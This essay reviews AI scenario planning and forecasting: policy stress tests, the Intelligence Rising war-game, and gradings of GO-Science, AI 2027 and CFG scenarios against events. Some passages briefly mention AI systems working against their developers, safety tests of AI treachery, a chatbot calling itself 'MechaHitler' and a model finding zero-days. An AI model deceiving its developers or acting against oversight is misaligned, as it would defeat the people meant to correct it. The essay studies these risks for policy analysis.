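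The essay also describes a plan by the AI company Anthropic that is meant to be useful whether making AI safe proves easy, moderately hard or impossible. The company wants better ways to make AI safe and to measure how safe it is. If safety is easy, the measurements will confirm it. If safety is impossible, the failed attempts to achieve it and the measurements should provide convincing evidence of the danger, but this will help only if someone acts on the evidence.

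Most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and Katzke accepts that planners must then judge which scenarios are likelier. This requires the kind of forecasting he distrusts, but the task is more manageable. If two strategies have different results only when AGI arrives within five years, planners can focus on how likely that is instead of assessing every scenario in the grid.

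### Following a policy through a story

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed checking policies against a concrete storyline to see whether they would take effect in time and who would have to carry them out.

A planner could use *AI 2027* to test a rule that AI companies must tell a regulator within three days if they find evidence that a system is working against them. The planner would have to decide who will send the report if the small committee at OpenBrain prefers silence, whether the regulator employs anyone who can assess the evidence, whether it can order a pause, and whether a government that fears losing a race with China would enforce that order. Any question without a good answer points to a gap in the rule.

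Planners risk tailoring the policy to one plot. For example, a duty on company staff would do nothing if outside researchers found the first evidence. Planners can reduce this risk by changing one important event in the story at a time and retesting the policy after each change.

### Intelligence Rising

Someone who tests a policy on paper has to guess how rivals will respond, but in the role-play game *Intelligence Rising*, other players choose those responses. The designers wanted to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about AI, according to the game's web page at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

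*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that usually has 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams that represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can make up, and decides how to use its AI research capacity. It commits to both before learning what the other teams have done, and can keep either secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, sometimes by rolling dice.

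Research moves the teams towards AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. New products also create problems, such as disinformation, that reduce global stability if nobody deals with them. If the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each team whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification. At the end, a dice roll usually decides whether the most advanced AI is safe.

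The lessons come from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 games. The game's three senior facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, reread their own forms and separately listed their answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which patterns recurred, and how running the games had changed their own views. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, then led a session in which the three sorted their answers into groups.

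They reported 12 recurring patterns, including these:

- Teams often stole AI secrets through cyberattacks, and a late theft could overturn the race.
- American companies usually sided with the American government and Chinese companies with China's, though the American companies deceived their government more often.
- Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but neglected it themselves as the race tightened.
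- In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and in those that did, cheating was common.
- Disruption to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. The best outcomes followed early cooperation, years of building trust and agreements with strong verification. The facilitators also came to believe that rivals need a guarantee that they will keep their independence whoever wins, because a state that expects to lose its independence has a reason to attack.

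### What the games cannot show

The same three people helped to design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions, interpreted the results and co-wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the facilitators regularly exchanged experiences, so their accounts are not independent. There are no forms for 26 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory, and dramatic endings tend to be easier to remember. The paper mostly uses phrases such as "in most games" instead of counts, so readers cannot check how common each pattern was.

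Some patterns in the results may come from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments were often too late. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. Teams may have refused to delay deployment partly because the game ends, and a team that holds back on the last turn has no later turn to benefit from its caution.

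The players were also atypical, as most were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The facilitators observed that, in the games, China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce catastrophic risk, but this is better evidence of how such players imagine China's leaders than of how those leaders would behave.

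The games can still show that a policy has a weakness. If players easily find a way to cheat on a draft treaty, real governments might find it too, even if the players were unrepresentative. The games are much weaker evidence of how likely cheating is. To learn whether inspections help, organisers could run many games from the same starting position, include inspections in a random half, and have outsiders score the results from recordings.

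### Has an exercise changed a decision?

None of these exercises is documented to have changed a government decision on AI. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely to stress-test policies. It describes how officials at the Department of Health and Social Care adapted three scenarios and refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators and others, but it names no strategy that the department changed. The Ottawa workshop led to recommendations, which a government may or may not adopt. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* saw large changes in players' beliefs, but they relied on impressions formed during and just after the games.

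The best-known success of scenario planning is outside AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Shell, which used it during the 1973 oil crisis and came through the crisis much better than its competitors, though the scenarios may not have been the reason.

Governments rarely publish their reasons for changing a plan, so some exercises may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. A department could easily reveal them. The labour ministry, for example, could write down the details of its grant before the workshop, then publish the final version and note which scenario prompted each change.

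## How have earlier AI scenarios held up?

Some AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. Since a set of scenarios is not a forecast, a fair test is whether events stayed within its range, whether it included the factors that turned out to matter, and how soon it needed revision.

A set of scenarios that runs from stagnation to superintelligence can pass this test too easily, because almost nothing can fall outside it. It therefore also matters whether events have ruled out part of the range. Broad headings such as "capability" cover nearly any news about AI. An early revision may mean that the set was poor or just that its writers were paying attention. Dated stories such as *AI 2027* allow a stricter test because readers can check each claim.

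### The first British set

GO-Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. These dates come from the foreword to the 2026 edition, but other parts of that edition date the first report to January 2024, April 2024 or April 2025. The set was replaced only 14 months after it was published, about two and a half years after it was written. A department that started using it in April 2025 was relying on evidence from autumn 2023, before AI systems that reason step by step became common. GO-Science had warned that parts of the set might soon become dated.

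By mid-2026, events were still within the range of the scenarios but had overtaken the lowest one, AI Disappoints. In that scenario, AI improves only somewhat between the early 2020s and 2030, and investors look for the next big thing. Instead, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and chatbots became agents that could work through long tasks with little help. The Government Office for Science concluded that AI was now unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and rewrote the scenario as Slow Burn. Investors could still lose confidence, as they do in 2028 in Slow Burn, but AI would have to get worse to match the capabilities described in AI Disappoints.

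The first set of scenarios was therefore most clearly wrong at the slow end. Its fast end is still untested, because even in the new Take-Off scenario, AI does not outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until 2029.

The set did better at identifying which factors would matter. The office reviewed its five critical uncertainties for the new edition and decided that they still covered the main ones. The developments it lists since 2023 fit under them: agents under capability, the growth of ChatGPT under use, Chinese open-weight models under access, and America's turn from safety towards growth under geopolitics. But the headings are so broad that this fit is weak evidence of foresight. The AI Wild West scenario is better evidence, because it describes many moderately capable systems in the hands of different actors, including authoritarian states. China's rise to the lead in open-weight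 models was a step in that direction.

The main gap in the first set of scenarios was jobs, which had no separate score. Augmented Growth, which combines heavy AI use with stable employment, appeared only in 2026.

### Comparing the two editions' scores

Four of the new scenarios have a close predecessor in the first edition. The table lists each score from the first edition, then the second. For Slow Burn's access score, it uses the 3 in the scenario itself rather than the 2 in the annex that compares the editions.

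| Old and new scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI Wild West → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

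The score in the second row drops from 3 to 1 because the scale has changed, not because the office now expects weaker AI in that future. Even a 1 now stands for systems well beyond those of 2026. In Open Frontier, which scores 1, AI writes nearly all code and can run cyberattacks that last for weeks. A department that had planned to act "when capability reaches 3" would now be waiting for a far more powerful system than the one it had in mind in 2023.

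The office also moved computing power out of the access column and job losses out of the use column, which changed what both columns mean.

Some of the changes correct flaws in the old set and have little to do with events. The office raised the score for use in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5 because AI can displace workers widely only if many firms adopt it, which was also true in 2023. The safety score of Take-Off fell from 4 to 1 partly because the office merged in another old scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which already had a 1. Knife's Edge's old score of 4 was odd anyway, since that scenario was about a system nobody could fully evaluate.

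Ten of the 20 scores differ between the editions, and the annex explains only six of the differences. It does not mention the lower capability and safety scores in Transformation Economy, or the changes to access and use in Take-Off. A team updating an old stress test should therefore reread the narratives and ignore the scores.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*. He described a 2022 that seemed plausible to him, then continued the story in the same way, year by year, up to 2026. He later used much the same method for *AI 2027*.

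*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) contains a reader's grades for every claim about the first three years. The totals below are sums of the yearly figures, because two of the published totals are each too low by one.

| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totally correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
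| Totally incorrect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of totally correct claims falls from 78 per cent in the first year to 50 and then 44 per cent, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the one before. This record is less impressive than some of the praise suggests. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, says that the essay got everything right, then lists the exceptions.

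Kokotajlo's most accurate predictions were about the direction of the technology. For 2025, he expected developers to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering, in groups of AI programs that call on one another and check one another's work. Developers now build agents in much this way. He predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, and he foresaw that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, then argue about what the results meant.

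Kokotajlo was wrong about how agents would arrive. He expected developers to train language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. An AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in his story, although he recalls that its human opponents did not know they were facing a machine.

He was also too optimistic about industry. In his scenario, the chip shortage eases in 2024, but the actual shortage got worse and new factories ran late. He agreed in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had probably overestimated the pace, but said he had put too few numbers on these claims for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

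The essay's largest error was about society. It predicted that AI propaganda would spread so widely that by 2026 political groups would have withdrawn into separate online worlds, each with its own technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but also that propaganda might be having the effect he predicted without anyone noticing. No evidence could refute that second suggestion. Although the essay predicted the technology well, anyone who used it in 2021 to plan for AI's social effects would have had a poor idea of how people would use AI.

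He may have judged himself too harshly on one point. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he told Collier that the true number was already in the billions. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even counting other chatbots, his original prediction may have been right.

### *AI 2027* after its first year

In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own story's claims about 2025. For each number, they compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. They report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change that takes 13 months in the story would take about 20. The table gives some of their results.

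| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when a leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, most of which was growing on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each subject first, because they consider compute less informative than capability. This made their story look less accurate, so they had little to gain from the choice.

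The result for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction one uses. On METR's 80 per cent measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path from the team's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the team's originally published curve, which contained an error.

The hardest quantity to grade was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. After publication, METR found in a trial that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project then decided that its starting estimate had been too high. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the story got a very low score for uplift even though uplift may have grown during the year. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the team attributed the low score mostly to this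 correction and added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the score to adjust the story's dates. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its leap from automated programming to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, 21 to 32 months later. At 65 per cent of that pace, the leap would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 49, in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

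This is a useful way to learn from a story, but it assumes that everything is late by the same proportion. The leap in the story happens because AI speeds up AI research, and the team knew less about that speedup, called uplift, than about any other measure. A company's revenue can run ahead of schedule without bringing the leap any closer.

Professional caution would not have prevented all of these errors. Respondents to a forecasting survey about 2025 expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual result was 81 per cent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that overshooting on benchmarks is not a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much.

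*AI 2027 Tracker*, a separate count, covers 53 claims, including some about later years. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline result is that 27 of the 53, or 51 per cent, are confirmed, ahead or on track. The figure would be 26 per cent if it included only confirmed claims, or 87 per cent if it left out the emerging and not yet testable ones. The tracker has no label for claims that prove wrong, so they can only be counted as behind.

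According to the tracker, some dangers arrived before the general capabilities that produce them in the story. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. In *AI 2027*, an AI reaches this level in early 2027, about a year later than in reality. A security agency that had relaxed its timetable because of the 65 per cent figure would have been unprepared.

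### CFG's near-term claims

The Centre for Future Generations published five storylines by Özcan and colleagues in July 2025, so only about a year of them can be checked. The storylines start from the same present and then diverge, which makes it possible to ask whether events have matched one better than the others. The table compares some of their claims with evidence from the British office, Lifland and Kokotajlo, and the tracker.

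| Claim | Storyline | Events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for huge data centres becomes harder to raise by late 2025 | Plateau | Building intensified and spending rose | Wrong |
| General-purpose agents progress slowly, while specialised ones catch on | Plateau | Coding agents spread fast, general ones struggled to find users | Right |
| Three American companies are neck and neck | Big AI | Leads of 0–2 months | Right |
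| Chinese developers lose momentum by early 2026 | Big AI | China became the leader in open-weight models | Mostly wrong |
| Capable agents are in widespread use by the end of 2025 | Take-off | True of coding, much less so elsewhere | Half right |
| In February 2026, new agents do in hours what took teams of engineers days | Take-off | The time horizon reached about 12 hours that month | Right direction, too strong |
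| A model finds zero-days by itself in mid- to late 2026 | Arms Race | Claude Mythos Preview did so some months earlier | Right, slightly late |

No scenario clearly fits events best. Plateau fits what happened with agents but not with money, and Big AI fits American competition but not China. This matches the British office's warning that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. A planner who decided in early 2026 that "we are in Take-off" because programming agents had improved sharply would also have accepted many other assumptions without evidence.

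Some claims are too vague to check. In Take-off, companies train models with ten times more compute than "previous generations" by early 2026, but CFG does not say which generation it means. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess is that nobody had by then completed a training run much larger than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they are very unsure.

Other scenarios are hard to check. In Arms Race, the American government starts a secret AI project in the second half of 2026. Only 200 people know about it, and officials deny that it exists, so a lack of public evidence would fit the scenario. The Chinese half of the plot is easier to test, because China's companies stop publishing model weights in the same months. In June 2026 the British office still described China as the leader in open-weight systems.

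A reviewer with construction experience could have questioned at least one claim on the day of publication. In Big AI, European countries are still arguing in late 2025 about where to build their giant AI computing centres, yet the first centres open in early 2026. In Diplomacy, the centres are still unfinished in early 2028. How long it takes to build a data centre depends more on permits and power lines than on the course of AI.

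### What a hit is worth

People who grade their own scenarios must decide which sentences count as predictions and how generously to read them. In *AI 2027*, coding agents take instructions through Slack and Teams. Lifland and Kokotajlo found little sign of this but counted the passage as right in spirit. They were stricter elsewhere, admitting that a passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it.

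They found it harder to judge a claim that AI systems would no longer behave as alarmingly in public as some had in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, which looks like a clear miss, except that a footnote in the story excludes incidents that users provoke, and users had partly provoked this one. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raised the broader problem that, unlike test scores and revenue, the claim that a model shares its makers' goals cannot be graded, at least until something goes badly wrong.

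Outside graders have to make similar choices. In Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, the chatbot boom fades in 2024, with most potential users already using chatbots. ChatGPT's weekly audience then quadrupled in just over a year, but readers still disagree about whether the claim was right.

Vague claims are also more likely to come true. Lifland acknowledges this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, but argues that a specific story is worth writing even if it is unlikely, because working through the details produces definite hypotheses. The gradings support him to some extent, since the most informative results came from numbers that turned out to be wrong, such as the predicted 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

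A correct prediction is strong evidence for a scenario only if it would have been surprising under a rival scenario. Suppose a reader considers a fast future and a slow one equally likely, and a prediction has a 90 per cent chance of coming true in the fast future and an 80 per cent chance in the slow one. If it comes true, the probability of the fast future rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the chances were instead 60 and 10 per cent, that probability would rise to 86 per cent.

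Many of the successful claims are of the first kind. *AI 2027* and CFG's Plateau both describe AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable, though superintelligence arrives two years later in *AI 2027* and progress stalls in Plateau. Being right about agents in 2025 therefore doesn't show which scenario is more accurate about 2027.

A set of several storylines is also more likely than a single story to include one that matches events. If each of five storylines independently has a 30 per cent chance of matching an event, at least one will match it 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so a team can usually point to a scenario that seems to have predicted it. To guard against this, the team could ask an outsider, on the day of publication, to list each storyline's dated claims and write down what would count as a miss.

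## Do these methods improve judgement, and should scenarios carry probabilities?

A scenario is useful only if it leads someone to think or act differently. Most research on whether this happens comes from fields other than AI, and most of it is about scenario planning. The 2026 experiments on futures wheels counted and rated what people wrote but did not test whether their judgement improved.

The evidence on scenario planning is thin too. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, find that most of the literature explains how to do it and asserts that it works, but rarely supports the claim in a robust or standard way. The EEA, the European Union's environment agency, reviewed 52 pieces of research evaluating scenario planning and still called for a broader evidence base. Methods also differ a lot, so a good result for one is weak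 evidence for the others. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, note that there are 23 distinct ways to create scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them.

### What Shell's success can show

In the early 1970s, Shell's planners wrote scenarios that ranged from oil-producing states restricting supply to continued growth without a crisis. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of this kind, according to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026). Other companies noticed, and by 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of scenario planning on field experts’ judgment of long-range investment decisions*).

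Shell's experience shows that scenarios can get leaders to consider a crisis before it happens, but not that the company did better because of them. Nobody knows how Shell would have fared without them, and many other things affect an oil company's results.

People also chose the Shell example because it was a success. If one in ten companies would do much better than its rivals in a crisis for reasons unrelated to scenarios, about 38 of the roughly 380 large companies that used the method in 1981 would have a success story to tell. McKiernan (2016), in *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience*, adds that the work at Shell had varying success and that its senior planners later promoted the method, so some of the praise comes from people judging their own work.

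MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a similar case at the delivery company UPS. Managers there decided to invest in retail locations because of a scenario called Brave New World, which described a deregulated global market very different from the one UPS faced in 2001. No one has documented as clear a link between a scenario and a decision in a government's AI policy. But the case does not show that the retail locations were a better investment than the alternatives.

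Comparing many companies only partly solves the problem. One comparison found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to take it up.

### Experiments with students

Many planners hope that scenarios will make people less overconfident, but two early experiments gave conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as market share, and the ranges became wider after the students had used scenarios. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students to forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only the second experiment had a control group, or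 because the business students knew more about what they were forecasting.

Schoemaker thought that scenarios widened the ranges through the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. On his account, writing a story about an extreme outcome makes it seem more likely, so people widen their ranges to include it. Derbyshire and colleagues report that two later attempts, including their own, failed to find the effect. These results cast doubt on Schoemaker's explanation but do not refute it, because one of the attempts measured how sure people were of a recommendation rather than the width of their ranges.

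*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the most favourable experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, a partial one or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. A minister with this bias might fund a course that "finds work for 60 trainees in 100" but reject the same course if told it "leaves 40 in 100 unemployed".

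The result on bias is more convincing than the result on decision quality, because participants rated the quality of their own decisions. A student who has just completed a long procedure may feel that the decision was good whether or not it was. Derbyshire and colleagues also doubt that the results carry over to executives, who have more experience and face messier problems than the students.

Scenarios may also help people abandon a strategy that has stopped working. Past success makes this harder because people are less likely to see the need for change. Audia and co-authors showed this by giving two groups the same business task but telling one that the company had been doing well and the other that it had been doing badly. In the business game described in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players could win only by switching strategy. Those who had imagined several futures were more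 likely to switch because they came to believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing before.

The labour ministry could easily face this problem. If its courses for office workers had succeeded for 20 years, its officials would have good reasons to trust them and might keep funding them well into a future like Transformation Economy. But a game is much simpler than a ministry, which may have to dismiss teachers and explain its decision to parliament when it changes course.

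### A field study of transport planners

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenario planning in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The participants were experienced people, including heads of transport companies, executives and government planners.

A few days before the first two workshops, participants said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one scenario, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario, and its members divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be and vetoed one to three as wasteful. In the afternoon, the groups compared their results. Participants answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end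 of the day. In the third workshop, participants instead said how flexible the agency's investment strategies should be.

| Workshop | What the experts judged | Answers compared | Result at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of answers changed, with no clear shift in overall confidence |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
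| Federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

Scenarios therefore changed many individual answers without making the experts more or less confident overall. But the study had no control group, and it counted an answer as changed even if only the expert's confidence had moved. People often answer a question slightly differently when asked again a few days later, so some of these changes would probably have happened without the scenarios.

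The changes tended to follow what a group had found in its scenario, which random wavering would not explain. After the morning session at the port, 39 of the 62 changed judgements about investments that a group had found useful in its scenario had become more favourable. Of the 70 changed judgements about investments the group had found wasteful, 48 had become less favourable.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the experts received their scenarios at random and the questionnaire asked about the next 30 years in general, not about the scenario. Being assigned a future with booming ports is no evidence that ports will boom, yet it seems to have made people more willing to invest in them. The experts may have discovered real advantages they had overlooked. They may also have followed their colleagues, because the researchers used the group's own votes to decide which investments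 were useful. Either way, organisers should let people see all the scenarios before asking what they recommend. This matters for the British stress test, which ideally gives each scenario to a separate group.

The workshops had the least effect on the judgements that experts were most certain about. In both of the first two workshops, only about 36 per cent of the highest-confidence judgements changed after the morning session, compared with roughly three-quarters of the rest. Part of the gap arises because someone who is already completely sure cannot become surer. But the pattern is still a bad sign if scenarios are meant to correct overconfidence.

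The shift towards flexibility is the most useful finding for AI policy, where a plan may need to change every year. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The 351 answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because they came from only 27 experts, who each judged 13 types of infrastructure. The experts could also see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, and after a day of discussing uncertainty they could easily have guessed which ones the organisers expected them to prefer. They still chose the least flexible strategy in half of their answers, possibly because American roads and railways were in such poor condition that they wanted work to start at once.

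None of this shows that the experts' judgement improved. To find that out, someone would have to check decades later which investments had been worth making.

### How to get better evidence

Some management scholars object to experiments because an organisation's strategy depends on many things, and a laboratory removes most of them. Derbyshire and colleagues reply with a medical comparison. A patient may need both a drug and social support, and the two may work better together than alone, but doctors still want to know what each does. Similarly, experiments can show the effect of part of a scenario exercise, while case studies show how that effect came about.

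They do not think any experiment on scenario planning has yet met the highest standard, which is to draw a random sample of the people who set strategy and randomly assign them to the exercise or a control group. Such an experiment would be hard to run inside one organisation, because participants would talk to the control group.

The Government Office for Science is well placed to run a better test, because it says departments regularly ask for its AI scenarios. It could offer workshops in a random order and use the departments still waiting as a control group. Every department would write down its plan and some dated predictions at the start and again six months later. Outsiders who did not know which departments had held a workshop would then judge the plans and score the predictions. The comparison would be imperfect because departments talk to one another, but it would be much better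 than asking participants whether they found the workshop useful.

### Why some teams give no probabilities

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people do not even know the range of possible outcomes, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Its five scenarios also overlap. The world could start in Augmented Growth and turn into Transformation Economy, so the five probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent, and it is unclear what would count as one of the scenarios coming true.

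The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods and decided against it. It wanted readers to take each possibility seriously and study the decisions that could lead there, instead of asking which was more probable. Its worry about how readers would react is sensible. A minister who saw "5 per cent" beside the Take-off scenario might skip the chapter, although a 5 per cent chance of losing control of AI would deserve a great deal of attention.

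Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, a program that generates scenarios from a model of a subject. They had another reason for not ranking its output, which was to give familiar futures no advantage over strange ones. In one test, the program started from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that did go to war in the next five years. The researchers built the model after the wars had begun, so the test was not a true forecast. Even if they had run it in 2021, a diplomat with time to work on only one or two of the five conflicts would have wanted to know which were most likely.

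### Why planners need them anyway

A planner who divides money between futures is making a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody writes down a number. Suppose the labour ministry could spend £50 million now on a system that pays emergency income support quickly. If mass unemployment arrived and the system did not exist, delays and errors would cost £200 million. The system is worth building if

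probability of mass unemployment × £200 million > £50 million,

which means a probability above 25 per cent. A ministry that turns the system down for lack of value is acting as if the probability were lower. It doesn't need a precise estimate, because 40 and 70 per cent lead to the same decision, but it does need to know which side of 25 per cent it is on.

Giving every scenario equal weight doesn't avoid the problem. The British set has two scenarios with slow progress, two with continued progress and one with a take-off, so equal weights would imply a 20 per cent chance of a take-off. If the office wrote a second take-off scenario, the implied chance would rise to 33 per cent, although nothing in the world had changed.

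The office also expresses likelihood in words, saying for example that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. Readers may take "likely" to mean anything from 55 to 95 per cent, so a number would at least show them what the office meant.

### One chance in 64

Suppose a planner builds a story from six of CFG's core parameters:

1. AI agents reliably complete ordinary office tasks.
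2. AI makes AI research at least three times faster.
3. The best American developer stays less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one.
4. Both governments launch huge projects to win the race.
5. No international safety agreement limits the most advanced AI.
6. Nobody finds a reliable way to align AI that is too capable for people to check.

Suppose each condition has a probability of one half, given that all the earlier ones hold. No single step seems far-fetched, and each leads naturally to the next. But the probability that all six hold is

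½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent.

The planner still has reason to consider the story, because most of the other combinations are also unlikely and several would call for the same preparations. A safety regulator might care mainly about the first two conditions, because capable agents and rapid automated research would require stronger oversight whatever China did. The probability that both hold is ½ × ½, or 1 in 4, which is 16 times the probability of the full story.

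The probability that a story with enough dates, names and conversations will come true in full is close to zero. To be useful, a probability should therefore cover a group of futures similar enough to call for the same response. If AI tripled the speed of research in June 2028 instead of March, the exact story would be false, but no regulator would plan differently because of those three months. Before estimating how likely *AI 2027* is, someone must decide which differences from the text would matter.

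A region needs clear boundaries, which CFG's thresholds can provide better than the loosely defined British scores.

### When more stories distort the estimates

Planners can also go wrong when they estimate probabilities for several scenarios. In experiments for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that imagining more possible outcomes led people to give probabilities that added up to more than one. Each outcome seemed more likely once they had thought about how it could happen, and they did not lower the other probabilities to compensate.

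Suppose officials first put the chance of slow AI progress at 60 per cent and fast progress at 40. They then read four different stories about fast progress and give each one 20 per cent. Fast progress now has 80 per cent and slow progress still has 60, which adds up to 140. When the officials scale the numbers back to 100, fast progress gets 57 per cent, so they now rate it more likely than slow progress just because someone wrote more stories about it.

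They can reduce this error by estimating the probability of each large region before reading any stories, then dividing it among the stories within that region and a remainder for futures nobody has described. In this case, the four fast stories and the remainder would have to share 40 per cent. If the officials found good reason in a story to think fast progress more likely, they could still raise the 40, but they would have to state the reason and lower the 60.

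### Turning a scenario into questions

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock have proposed combining the two methods by tying scenarios to questions that forecasters can answer. Scenarios help planners identify questions worth asking, and the forecasts then show which kind of future is becoming more likely. In the essay for Convergence Analysis, Katzke also recommends using scenarios to choose what to forecast.

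The labour ministry could start with CFG's threshold for automated AI research, which AI meets if it could deliver the threefold speed-up, even if nobody uses it that way. An unused capability is hard to observe, so the ministry should reword the condition to require that an outside auditor confirm, by the end of 2028, that AI has made research at a leading company at least three times faster. It would then ask forecasters three questions.

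| Question | Invented forecast |
|---|---|
| Will an auditor confirm the threefold speed-up by the end of 2028? | 30% |
| If so, will British unemployment exceed 8 per cent in the last quarter of 2030? | 40% |
| If not, will British unemployment exceed 8 per cent in that quarter? | 10% |

The overall probability of high unemployment is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19.

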